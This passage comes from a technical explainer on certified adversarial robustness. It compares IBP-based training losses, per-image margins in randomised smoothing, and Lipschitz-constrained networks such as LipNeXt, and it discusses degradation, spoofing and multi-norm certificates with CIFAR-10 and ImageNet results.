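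Deep networks made the weighted average hard to use. In a standard 18-layer network, the IBP loss at the start of training was more than 10¹⁰ times as large as in the shallower networks common in certified training. If the attack loss is 1 and the IBP loss is 10¹⁰, MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives about a billion, and the bound drowns out everything else. De Palma and colleagues mostly used Exp-IBP instead, which multiplies powers of the two losses:

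L = L_attack^(1−α) × L_IBP^α.

With the same numbers, Exp-IBP gives 10.

They also propose ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less computation. It multiplies the width of the input interval by the absolute values of the weights, layer by layer, in one extra pass through the network. In the one-pixel network, the input interval is 0.2 wide and the penalty is (2 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.6. This equals the width of the IBP interval, which runs from −0.1 to 0.5, because both ReLU units stay on across the whole input interval. Where some units switch off, ForwAbs overestimates the width.

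The benefits depended on the limit and the dataset. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network trained for 160 passes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack alone | 37.8% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| One-step attack with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 14.4% | 4.3% |
| Pure IBP | 29.4% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| Ten-step PGD attack | 40.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |

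CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Adversarial training with the ten-step attack still performed best on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Pure IBP performed best only at large limits on CIFAR-10, where every method's accuracy is close to the 10% that guessing would achieve.

The original labels are also least trustworthy at those large limits. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which l-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10. Some of the changes a network resists at 24/255 therefore probably alter what people see.

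### Margins that differ between images

No single limit suits every image. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* therefore proposes varying the required margin from image to image, but practical methods have run into difficulties.

For randomised smoothing, the defender would choose a noise level σ for each image, large where the classes are far apart and small where they are close. In high dimensions this breaks the certificate. Noise with σ = 0.5 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image almost always has a length close to 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35. If a nearby image used σ = 0.53, its noise would have a length of about 29.4. The noisy copies of the two images would then hardly overlap, even if the images were nearly identical.

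The vote shares alone can't rule out a base classifier that assigns label A to every input within 28.5 of the first image and label B to every input further away. The first image would then get almost all its votes for A and its neighbour almost all for B, so no certificate around the first image could cover the neighbour.

The noise clouds of neighbouring images overlap only if σ changes by no more than a few per cent between them. A change of one standard deviation in the length of the noise corresponds to a relative change in σ of 1/√(2d), where d is the input dimension. This is 1.3% for CIFAR-10 and about 0.2% for a standard ImageNet input. Súkeník and colleagues proved that this curse of dimensionality is general and forces σ to vary very slowly. This restriction helps explain why varying σ did so little for the weakest classes in their experiments.

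Networks with a known Lipschitz constant allow more freedom during training, because the certificate depends only on the final scores. Brau and colleagues describe several losses that use this freedom. The simplest penalises an image only while its correct class leads by less than the required amount. The required lead is 0.2 for an l2 radius of 36/255 (0.14) and a Lipschitz constant of 1. An image with a lead of 0.5 adds nothing to the loss, so training stops pushing the boundary away from it.

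A loss called EMMA makes the required lead depend on which class is currently the runner-up, so training concentrates on that close competitor. Another loss, from the network BRONet, gives less weight to images that already exceed the target, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

These losses set margins according to how easy or hard each input is for the network. To prevent invariance errors, they would have to set margins according to how far an image can change before people label it differently, which the defender doesn't know. A few altered pixels might turn a 3 into a 5 even when the network certifies the 3 easily, and none of these losses would lower that image's margin below the target radius to account for this.

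### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit need no separate verifier. Brau and colleagues group these designs by how they keep each layer from stretching distances. Many of the designs use orthogonal matrices, such as rotations, which leave the length of every vector unchanged.

Some designs add a penalty to the training loss when a weight matrix W departs from orthogonality, usually the squared size of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix. This makes W only approximately orthogonal. Other designs let training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and pass it through a formula that always produces an exactly orthogonal matrix, such as exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, this formula gives a rotation whose angle depends on θ. However, the computer has to evaluate the formula in every layer throughout training.

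A third group of methods starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only by small rotations, so they remain orthogonal after every step. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation enough to train networks with billions of weights this way. The steps are so small that a short formula, I + A + A²/2, is usually accurate enough to approximate the rotation generated by A. Once per pass through the data, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

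LipNeXt also needed a replacement for convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image, apart from a possible change of sign. The model therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

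The table compares several designs on CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm. The last row used extra training images produced by a diffusion model.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
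| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Enlarging the model alone raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images reversed it. This gain is consistent with Prach and Lampert's finding that certified accuracy depends heavily on the amount of data.

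On ImageNet, a version with two billion weights had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had 14.2%. In tests on 400 of the classes, certified accuracy kept rising, from 22.9% to 30.0%, as Hu and colleagues widened the network.

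These are large improvements for Lipschitz networks, but randomised smoothing had achieved more on ImageNet seven years earlier. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, more than three times 36/255. An operator who needs a certificate for every input might still prefer the Lipschitz network, because it certifies an image far faster.

Fast certificates depend on the limit being correct. LipNeXt trains in a low-precision number format, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Small errors multiply across layers, so if each of 64 layers stretched distances by 0.1% more than assumed, the true constant would be nearly 7% higher than assumed and the computed radii correspondingly too large. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches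 the true value from below, so stopping it early can make the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above.

### Degradation and spoofing against Lipschitz networks

An image certified at 2ε resists degradation attacks at ε, so a Lipschitz network's certified accuracies give a guarantee against these attacks without a test attack. For example, a system that checks at 36/255 will keep giving certified, correct answers under such attacks on every image counted in the certified accuracy at 72/255.

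Under attack, the smaller LipNeXt is still guaranteed to classify 59.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without abstaining, compared with 71.2% when nobody attacks. For the version trained with extra images, the figures are 68.6% and 81.7%. An attacker could therefore force either model to abstain on at most about 12 or 13 more images in every hundred. AOL loses fewer than 8, because its design trades clean accuracy for wider margins. If the operator and the attacker both work at 54/255, the column for 108/255 applies, and AOL's 49.0% beats the smaller LipNeXt's 45.9%. Ranking the designs by how much they degrade under attack thus gives a different order from ranking them by clean accuracy.

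The figures aren't enough to tell how vulnerable these networks are to spoofing. To replace a correct certificate of radius 36/255 with a wrong one of the same radius, an attacker has to change the image by at least 72/255, or 0.28. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this is 1.3 brightness levels per colour value, which nobody would notice. The change needed may be much larger, since it depends on how far the image is from the regions of the wrong classes. Hu and colleagues focus on clean and certified accuracy, and neither measures that distance.

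Invariance attacks inside the certified ball are less of a concern at these radii because the certificates cover only very small changes. An l2 change of 36/255 alters each value by less than one brightness level if spread evenly, and it seems unlikely to turn one object into another. The network may still be insensitive to larger changes that people can see, as the MNIST networks trained at small limits were.

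### Certificates for several norms

An attacker can avoid a certificate by choosing changes that the certificate's norm measures badly. Tramèr and colleagues cite several studies in which training against one kind of perturbation reduced robustness to others. A natural remedy is to certify the same image under more than one norm.

An l2 certificate covers large changes to a few colour values, which an l-infinity certificate doesn't. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 certificate of 108/255 covers a change of 108 brightness levels to a single value or 1.9 levels to every value. An image with both certificates is safe from any change that either one covers.

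Every l-infinity change of 1.9/255 fits inside the l2 ball of radius 108/255, so the largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt has an l-infinity certified accuracy of at least 55.8% at 1.9/255. Pure IBP and AD-CERT, which train for l-infinity directly, reach 55.99% and 65.08% at 2/255. Their l-infinity certificates give almost no l2 protection. If a defender can train for only one norm, l2 therefore gives broader protection at these sizes, though its l-infinity certified accuracy is about nine points below that of the best l-infinity method. Part of LipNeXt's result comes from the generated images, which the l-infinity networks didn't have.

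A defender could also train for both norms, by adding a certified loss for each or by always lowering the larger of the two. The same network would have to reduce both losses, so its clean accuracy would probably fall. The Lipschitz certificate works for any l_p norm, as Brau and colleagues show, but it needs a separate constant for each norm, and layers designed to preserve l2 lengths may have a large constant under another norm.

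The method can also work with distances that are not norms. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier certified by edit distance, the number of characters or words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. A bound on how fast the scores change per edit gives the certified number of edits. Even one edit can reverse a text's meaning. If edits are counted in words, deleting "not" from a film review is one edit, and a classifier certified for one edit has to give both versions the same label.

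The same holds for images. Each additional norm enlarges the set of inputs that must share one label, which makes it more likely that people would label one of them differently. To spoof a certificate, an attacker still has to move the input outside that larger set, but can then obtain certificates for the wrong label under every norm at once. Covering more norms makes small attacks harder, but inputs that people would label differently can still be forced to share a label, and certificates can still be spoofed.
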